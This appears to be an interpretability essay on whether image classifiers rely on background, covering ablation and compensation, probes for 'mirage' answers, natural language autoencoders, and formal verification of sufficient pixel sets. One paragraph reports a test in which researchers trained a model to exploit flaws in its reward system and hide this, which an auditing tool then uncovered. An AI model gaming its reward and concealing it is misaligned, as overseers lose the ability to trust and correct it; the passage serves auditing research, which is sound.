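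In a smaller model, GPT-2 small, the compensation can be almost complete. When the model completes a sentence like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three components called name-mover heads help it answer "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name, initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

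Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component as long as the main components are working. Both can have the same activation and gradient, and no effect when removed alone. This is the overdetermination puzzle inside the network. If a tester disables a classifier's main water detector and the classifier still answers "duck", the tester may conclude that the prediction did not rely on water, even though a second water detector has taken over.

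Their remedy is to measure the effect of removing each candidate both in the intact model and after removing the main components, then rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. In GPT-2 small, this ranking separated the known backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. The AUC fell to about 0.40 when Gong and colleagues first removed three other heads instead of the main components, even though removing them did similar damage. The method needs only a few runs of the model per candidate, but a tester must already know the main components, such as the first water detector, before using it to look for a second.

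Whether the backups are really dormant is a matter of dispute. Ahmad and colleagues argue that most apparent repair comes from components that were active all along. They varied the strength λ of the main neurons' signal, from 1 in the intact model through 0, where the signal is gone, to −1, where it is reversed. The contribution of another component to the right answer followed a straight line,

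E(λ) = own + γλ.

With own = 1 and γ = −2, for example, a component opposes the right answer by 1 in the intact model and supports it by 1 once the signal is gone. The same fixed rule produces both outputs, though an observer who compared only the output before and after would think a helper had switched on. Of the 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these pushed against the main signal. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads followed the line, and all seven pushed against the main signal.

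Gong and colleagues' proof is compatible with Ahmad and colleagues' account, because it shows only that a perfectly dormant backup is possible. The two accounts still differ on what took part in the original prediction. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, the backups took part by opposing the answer, and removing the main neurons gives a misleading picture of both. However, Ahmad and colleagues' linear rule held only for signals within the model's normal range. They also selected components with readable labels, so the high share of components that opposed the answer may not be typical.

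Most of this evidence comes from language models, but McGrath and colleagues mention earlier work on image classifiers built as residual networks, a layered design. That work found that these classifiers behave like a collection of shallower networks and that their layers often do not depend on one another. Such a design would make compensation rather likely, but nobody has measured it for the 21 classifiers in Tian and colleagues' study.

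Internal experiments still have one clear advantage over altering the picture, because they could show whether the classifier used the pond or only had it as a backup. If we can locate the component that handles ponds, we can check whether it contributed to the prediction when the duck was in view.

### A probe for imaginary images

*Mirage Probes* uses probes to test whether a model's activations can reveal if it would have given the same answer to a question about a picture without the picture. This is almost exactly the question that the false-negative problem raises.

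The researchers ran each question with and without its image. They labelled a response "mirage-like" if both runs gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said it could not answer without the image. They left out cases in between. To stop the probes from learning the questions' topics, they reworded each question four times and looked for pairs in which one wording led to a mirage-like response and another did not.

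The results cover two models and three benchmarks. On the reworded pairs, simple probes of the models' running totals matched the labels 57% to 75% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A program that used only the words of the responses matched the labels 45% to 67% of the time. The probes did better in every comparison, but in one of them by only 68.0% to 66.7%. On the larger set without matched pairs, the program often did better than the simple probes.

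Another kind of probe used the difference between the activations with and without the image, and it was right 71% to 97% of the time on the reworded pairs. This accuracy is less impressive than it seems, because the labels come from comparing the model's behaviour in the same two conditions, so the probe's input already contains much of what determined the label.

The labels are the larger difficulty. A model asked whether an X-ray shows pneumonia might answer "no" by default when it has no image, and also after correctly examining a healthy lung. The method would label the second response mirage-like even though the model used the image. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, a probe that matches 90% of them is right about whether the model used the image only 74% of the time, assuming the probe's mismatches are independent of the label errors. The labels are only a proxy for reliance on the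 image, so a probe trained on them cannot provide independent ground truth.

The paper also proposes two kinds of mirage. In one, the model relies on the wording of the question, and in the other it builds a false internal image and answers from that. Some of the evidence fits this proposal. On the radiology benchmark, where the probes worked best, 98% of the mirage-like responses were to questions that a person would need the image to answer, compared with 58% and 50% on the other two benchmarks. But when the researchers trained probes only on questions of this type from the other benchmarks, their accuracy was still only about 58%. The researchers suggest this is because models and people differ in which questions require the image.

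They present the two mechanisms as a hypothesis, and acknowledge that their findings are correlations and that they have not tested whether the directions their probes found cause mirages. They do establish that activations differ somewhat between the two groups of responses, even when an image is present.

### Explanations in plain English

Natural language autoencoders, introduced by researchers at Anthropic in 2026, describe a model's activations in words, whereas a probe gives a yes-or-no answer. One copy of a language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short English description. Another copy, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. Training reduces the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² between the original activation, h, and the reconstruction, ĥ. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

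Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can score well without being true of what the activation does, because it only has to identify the activation for the reconstructor to rebuild it. For example, a description of an image classifier's activation might be "open water is present, and the classifier is using it to answer 'duck'". The first half may be enough to rebuild the activation, but the false-negative problem concerns the second half. Replacing that half with "and the classifier is ignoring it" would affect the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction, whether or not they were true.

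Their argument is conceptual, but they support it with one of Anthropic's own experiments. The developers deleted individual claims about the input text from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims worsened it most, followed by false but related claims, then false and unrelated ones. If the score measured truth, related falsehoods should be no more useful than unrelated ones. Invented details also did not become rarer during training. But the trends were noisy, and the experiment did not cover claims about the model's own processing.

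The developers recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses and testing them by other means, even when the reconstruction is good, and they did so in their case studies. In one, the descriptions indicated that a model planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, computed how the reconstructed activation changed, and added that change to the model. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. In another, the descriptions suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 mistook an English-speaking user for a Russian one, which led the researchers to faulty training data.

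The technique also did well in a test where the correct answer was known, because researchers had trained the model to exploit flaws in its reward system and to hide this. An auditing program that could read the descriptions identified the cause without access to the training data, which auditors with earlier tools had not managed. This result is stronger than most of those for heat maps because nobody had told the auditor what to look for.

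Šekrst and Geld reply that independent checks are available mainly where they are least needed. Ordinary behaviour is easy to test, and the researchers in the exercise knew the answer because they had planted it, but users have no such answer for a model in normal use. Šekrst and Geld propose that users separate the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that explains it, and mark the explanation as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it. They also propose that users report how often the checkable claims turn out to be invented, and demand stronger evidence when a mistake would have serious consequences.

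### Using interventions to count misses

The best internal evidence comes from interventions that test a specific prediction. Šekrst and Geld take as their standard an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A map of the computation suggested that the model first represented "Texas" and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This probably would not have happened if the explanation had been wrong. One weakness is that the features belonged to a more readable substitute for the original model, though the researchers observed the effect in the original. Producing such a map took a great deal of work for each prompt.

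An experiment of this kind could give testers their first confirmed cases of reliance among predictions that a test did not flag. Suppose a tester draws 200 unflagged "duck" predictions at random, finds the feature that represents water and suppresses it in each case. If the label changes for 30 of them, at least 15% of the sample relied on water. Suppression, like painting over pixels, might disturb the network in other ways, so the tester would also have to suppress unrelated features of similar strength, much as Gong and colleagues removed matched sets of heads.

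The 15% would be a minimum under the broad standard, which counts any reliance on the background as a fault. Under the narrow standard, the tester would also have to show that those 30 predictions did not use the duck. That requires a negative result, which compensation makes hard to trust. The other 170 predictions would remain undecided because a second water feature may have compensated and kept the label the same.

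## Proving that a prediction does not depend on the background

Suppressing a classifier's water feature can confirm that a "duck" prediction relied on water, but it can't confirm that the prediction didn't. That claim covers every background the photograph could have had, and follow-up images test only a few. Researchers in formal verification, who prove mathematically what a program can and cannot do, have a way to make claims about all possible backgrounds at once.

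They look for a sufficient feature set. Let x be a picture, f(x) its predicted label and S a set of its pixels. The set S is sufficient if

f(x_S, z) = f(x) for every allowed z,

where x_S stands for the original values of the pixels in S and z for the values of all the others. If S contains exactly the duck's pixels and z can be anything, no background can change the label. Most researchers allow much less. In the experiments of Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, each pixel outside S may differ from its original value by at most a small amount ε, the perturbation radius.

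### How a verifier finds a sufficient set

A neural network verifier is a program that checks claims of this kind. The tester specifies the network, the pixels in S, the range allowed for the other pixels, and the outcome to rule out, which is that another label scores at least as high as the original one. The verifier either proves that no allowed picture produces this outcome or returns one that does, called a counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the classifier on it. With large networks, the verifier often runs out of time before doing either, so *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) distinguishes three results: proved, refuted and undecided.

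A network with three inputs is enough to show the steps. The inputs are a bill (x₁), feathers (x₂) and water (x₃), each between 0 (absent) and 1 (clearly visible). There are two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = max(0, x₃).

The score for "duck" is 2h₁ + 2h₂, and the score for "other" is always 1. A photograph with all three inputs at 1 is labelled "duck" because "duck" scores 4 and "other" scores 1. The tester starts with every input fixed and frees one more at each step, letting it take any value from 0 to 1.

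| Free inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Score for "duck" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 0 to 1 | 1 | 2 to 4 | proved |
| Bill, feathers | 0 to 1 | 1 | 2 to 4 | proved |
| Bill, feathers, water | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 4 | refuted by (0, 0, 0) |

The water therefore has to stay fixed, and the sufficient set is {water}. If the tester frees the water first, that step also succeeds, because the score is still at least 2. The tester then can't free either the feathers or the bill, so the sufficient set is {bill, feathers}. Both sets are irreducible, meaning that no member can be freed without breaking the guarantee. The prediction is overdetermined, and the order of the steps determines which of the two sets the tester finds. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in which one feature is enough and so is a pair of others.

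The example also shows why a tester cannot free several inputs at once just because each passed a separate check. The prediction holds when either the water or the duck varies alone, but it can change when both vary. Boumazouza and colleagues instead estimate the most that each pixel could contribute towards another label, and free a group of pixels only if these contributions together are too small to change the prediction.

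In a larger network, the ranges are usually too wide. If two neurons both equal x₃ and the output is their difference, the output is always 0, but a verifier that treats the neurons separately will calculate a range of −1 to 1. It can narrow the range by splitting the problem into cases by whether each neuron is active or switched off. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with every neuron, so 20 neurons can require about a million cases.

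### What current tools can handle

Bassan and colleagues save time by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network outputs ranges wide enough to contain the original network's outputs, so any set that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. A set can be sufficient for the original but not for the smaller network, so the program splits merged neurons again when a proof fails. The method reduced computing time by 36% to 56%.

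The table gives average results for small pictures from MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (traffic signs) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Work | Pictures and network | Radius | Pixels kept fixed | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Explaining, Fast and Slow* | MNIST, 1,400 hidden neurons | 0.01 | 204 of 784 | 2 minutes |
| *Explaining, Fast and Slow* | GTSRB, small convolutional network | 0.01 | 231 of 1,024 | 2.8 hours |
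| *Explaining, Fast and Slow* | CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 0.001 | 308 of 1,024 | 20 minutes |
| De Palma and colleagues | MNIST, 20 hidden neurons | 0.1 | 71 of 784 | 21 seconds |
| De Palma and colleagues | MNIST, about 230,000 hidden neurons | 0.25 | 457 of 784 | 74 minutes |
| De Palma and colleagues | CIFAR-10, about 230,000 hidden neurons | 0.063 | 733 of 1,024 | 109 minutes |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | MNIST, small convolutional network | 0.05 | 114 of 784 | 34 seconds |
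| Boumazouza and colleagues | CIFAR-10, residual network with five convolutional layers | 0.008 | 548 of 1,024 | 32 minutes |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the networks, radii and computers differ. For *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, the set sizes were reached within a time limit, while the times are averages for finishing the search. The figures for the 230,000-neuron network come from only three pictures per dataset, and many of the fixed pixels are undecided cases (249 of the 457 for MNIST). The last row describes the main stage of the search, which freed 476 pixels. The paper reports fewer freed pixels, 241, for the full procedure and does not explain the difference.

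These pictures are at most 32 pixels wide. A typical ImageNet classifier takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, 49 times as many pixels as in a CIFAR-10 picture. The largest network in the table was also trained specifically to withstand small changes, which makes proofs easier.

However, most of the time goes into searching for S. A tester who already has the duck's outline can run the verifier once to check whether those pixels are sufficient. This is much faster, though the result may still be "undecided".

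Proofs of this kind also allow a direct count of wrong passes, which image tests have so far lacked. Anchors and SIS, two popular methods, look for sufficient sets of pixels by sampling settings for the remaining pixels. When Bassan and colleagues checked the results with a verifier, 25% and 22% of the sets (for Anchors and SIS respectively) were sufficient on MNIST, 17% and 6% on GTSRB, and 3% and 0% on CIFAR-10, so most of the sets that had passed by sampling were insufficient. The standard is strict, since one contrived pattern of noise is enough to refute a set, but the result shows that a sample of altered pictures is weak evidence about all of them.

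### Why the smallest set is so hard to find

An irreducible set may be much larger than necessary, as {bill, feathers} is twice the size of {water}. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that doing better is hard, since checking whether a given set is sufficient is co-NP-complete for ordinary multilayer networks. A single counterexample quickly shows that a set is insufficient, but no known method can always confirm quickly that no counterexample exists.

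Deciding whether a sufficient set of at most k pixels exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe to be harder still. The program has to search for a set and, for each candidate, check that every setting of the remaining pixels keeps the label. Even if a verifier answered every question instantly, the number of questions would, under standard assumptions, grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem in the worst case. Some pictures may be easier, but this worst case explains why the methods in the table look only for irreducible sets or approximations to them.

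The problem becomes much easier if each input contributes separately. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, study networks of the form

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where each fᵢ is a small network with one input. Suppose the score is 10 points above the threshold, and varying four inputs could lower it by at most 1, 2, 3 and 8 points. The first three together can cost only 6 points, so the program frees them and fixes the fourth. Once it has sorted the inputs by these worst-case losses, it can find the cut-off by repeatedly halving the list, so the number of questions about the whole network grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. On three medical and financial datasets, the smallest sets contained four to six features on average and took between 36 seconds and about five minutes to find. On two of these datasets,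 the researchers also tried replacing the proofs with 1,000 evenly spaced samples per question. Only 31% and 25% of the resulting sets were sufficient.

Additive models are a poor fit for pictures because recognizing a duck depends on how its parts are arranged, not on separate pixels. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove that the problem becomes fully difficult again once a model can combine even a small, fixed number of features at a time. The difficulty disappears if the interactions stay within small, separate groups, or if the tester accepts a stricter definition of sufficiency that may require larger sets. With small groups, their sets were smaller than those from the one-at-a-time method on all nine datasets. On German Credit, their sets averaged 31% of the features instead of 55% to 66%. All nine datasets consist of tables.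 In a convolutional network, overlapping filters would probably join nearly all the pixels into one large group.

The smallest sufficient set may not be the one a tester wants for the false-negative problem. In the toy network, the smallest such set is {water}, although the duck alone is also enough. A tester who wants to know whether the duck is enough should check the duck's pixels directly.

### What a certificate says about the pond

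A proof that the duck's pixels are sufficient certifies that prediction. If the proof allows the other pixels to take any values, no farmyard, lawn or empty sky could have changed the label, whereas MR-2 covers only three flat colours. Neither the classifier that needs both a duck and a pond (f = O and B) nor one that uses only the pond (f = B) can get such a certificate. A verifier that runs out of time gives no certificate, so if the software is sound, its limits cause false alarms rather than misses.

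"Any values" is a strict requirement, because it includes a background full of hens and any pattern of noise that misleads the network. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) let the free features vary over their entire range on traffic signs. In the 70 cases they evaluated, an average of 844 features had to stay fixed. Some of these may only reflect the time limit, since they count undecided questions as failures. If a good classifier fails this test because of hens in the background, we learn little about whether it used the pond.

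A small radius has the opposite problem, because it can produce false negatives. If every background pixel can change by only 0.01, the water stays blue, and the classifier that answers "tiger shark" whenever an image contains enough blue water gives the same label. The verifier will correctly prove that the shark's pixels are sufficient, although the classifier does not use them. The smallest radius in the table, 0.001, is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

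In such cases the empty set is sufficient too. If the inputs of the toy network can change by at most 0.2, the score for "duck" never falls below 2.8, so the label holds with nothing fixed. A tester should also check that the label can change when every pixel is free. In their comparison on digits and traffic signs, Boumazouza and colleagues averaged their results only over pictures for which the network was not robust.

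Allowing every blend of, say, twelve photographed backgrounds may be a useful compromise, and it is generally possible because verifiers tend to accept any range that linear constraints can describe. A proof would then cover large changes without covering every possible pattern of noise. Many of the blends would look unnatural, but they would include all twelve real scenes.

Even a certificate that covers every possible background only covers changes to the background pixels, and the duck's own pixels can contain information about the pond. Water reflects light onto the feathers. It also hides the legs, so the visible part of a swimming duck ends in a nearly straight line. A classifier could use that line as a sign of water, and the certificate would not rule this out because the duck's pixels stay fixed. If the label depends on this clue, the certificate is valid, but the classifier may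 still fail on a duck standing on a lawn.

The certificate also covers only one photograph. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) considers sets of input features that are sufficient to determine a model's prediction on every possible input. Checking whether a set is sufficient in this sense is co-NP-hard even for a single-layer network, although checking it for one input is easy. The global check is also less useful for photographs, because the pixels that show a duck in one photograph may show water in another.

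### The second proof

A certificate for every background proves that the background makes no difference when the duck is present, but the pond alone might still be enough to produce the label (f = O or B). To exclude this, the tester also has to prove that the classifier does not answer "duck" when the pond is present and the duck is absent. Together, the two proofs would rule out reliance on the background in the sense defined earlier.

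It is hard to describe the absence of a duck as a range of pixel values. If the pixels in the duck's region can take any values, one allowed filling is the original duck, so the claim is false. The tester would already need a perfect duck detector to exclude only the fillings that show a duck.

Current tools can attempt a narrower version on small networks. The tester could allow every flat colour in the duck's region, which is a linear constraint with three numbers to vary. One proof would cover all 16.8 million colours of an ordinary image file, instead of the 3 or 15 that Tian and colleagues tried. But if the flat patch makes the network predict "crossword puzzle", the proof will succeed even though the pond would have been enough to produce the original prediction with a less conspicuous filling. None of the experiments above combines the two proofs.

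### Classifiers that never receive the background

Instead of proving that a classifier ignores the background, developers can build one that never sees it. A first program draws a mask m around the object, with 1 for each pixel to keep and 0 for the rest, and the classifier g receives only the pixels that remain:

f(x) = g(m · x).

If the mask is fixed, nothing outside it can affect the prediction. This holds for every background and for networks of any size, and it doesn't require a verifier. If a person draws the mask, the guarantee is as strong as a certificate for every background. It also rules out the model using the pond as a backup, as long as the mask contains no trace of the pond.

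In normal use, though, a second network has to draw the mask, and it needs the whole picture to do so. The background can then influence the classifier's answer through the mask. A mask network that has learned to use ponds as a shortcut for finding ducks may miss a duck on a lawn, and the classifier then receives an empty picture.

A mask that is too loose leaves some water around the duck, and a classifier trained on such cut-outs can learn to use that water. If the mask is too tight, it may remove the bill. The mask's shape can also reveal the label, as in Rong and colleagues' experiment. Their masks came from an explanation method rather than object outlines, but the straight lower edge of a swimming duck could be a similar clue.

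Misses are easier to count here mainly because people can see some of these errors, such as water left in a cut-out. If inspectors find no water in 300 randomly chosen cut-outs, the earlier bound of about 1% for 300 clean tests applies to the share of cut-outs that contain visible water. This bounds how often the background can reach the classifier through visible water, but not through subtler routes such as reflected light.

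A classifier that ignores the background cannot use legitimate evidence there, such as the court around a very small ball. Developers who accept such evidence would make the classifier less accurate by removing it, and they would not want a proof that the classifier ignores it.
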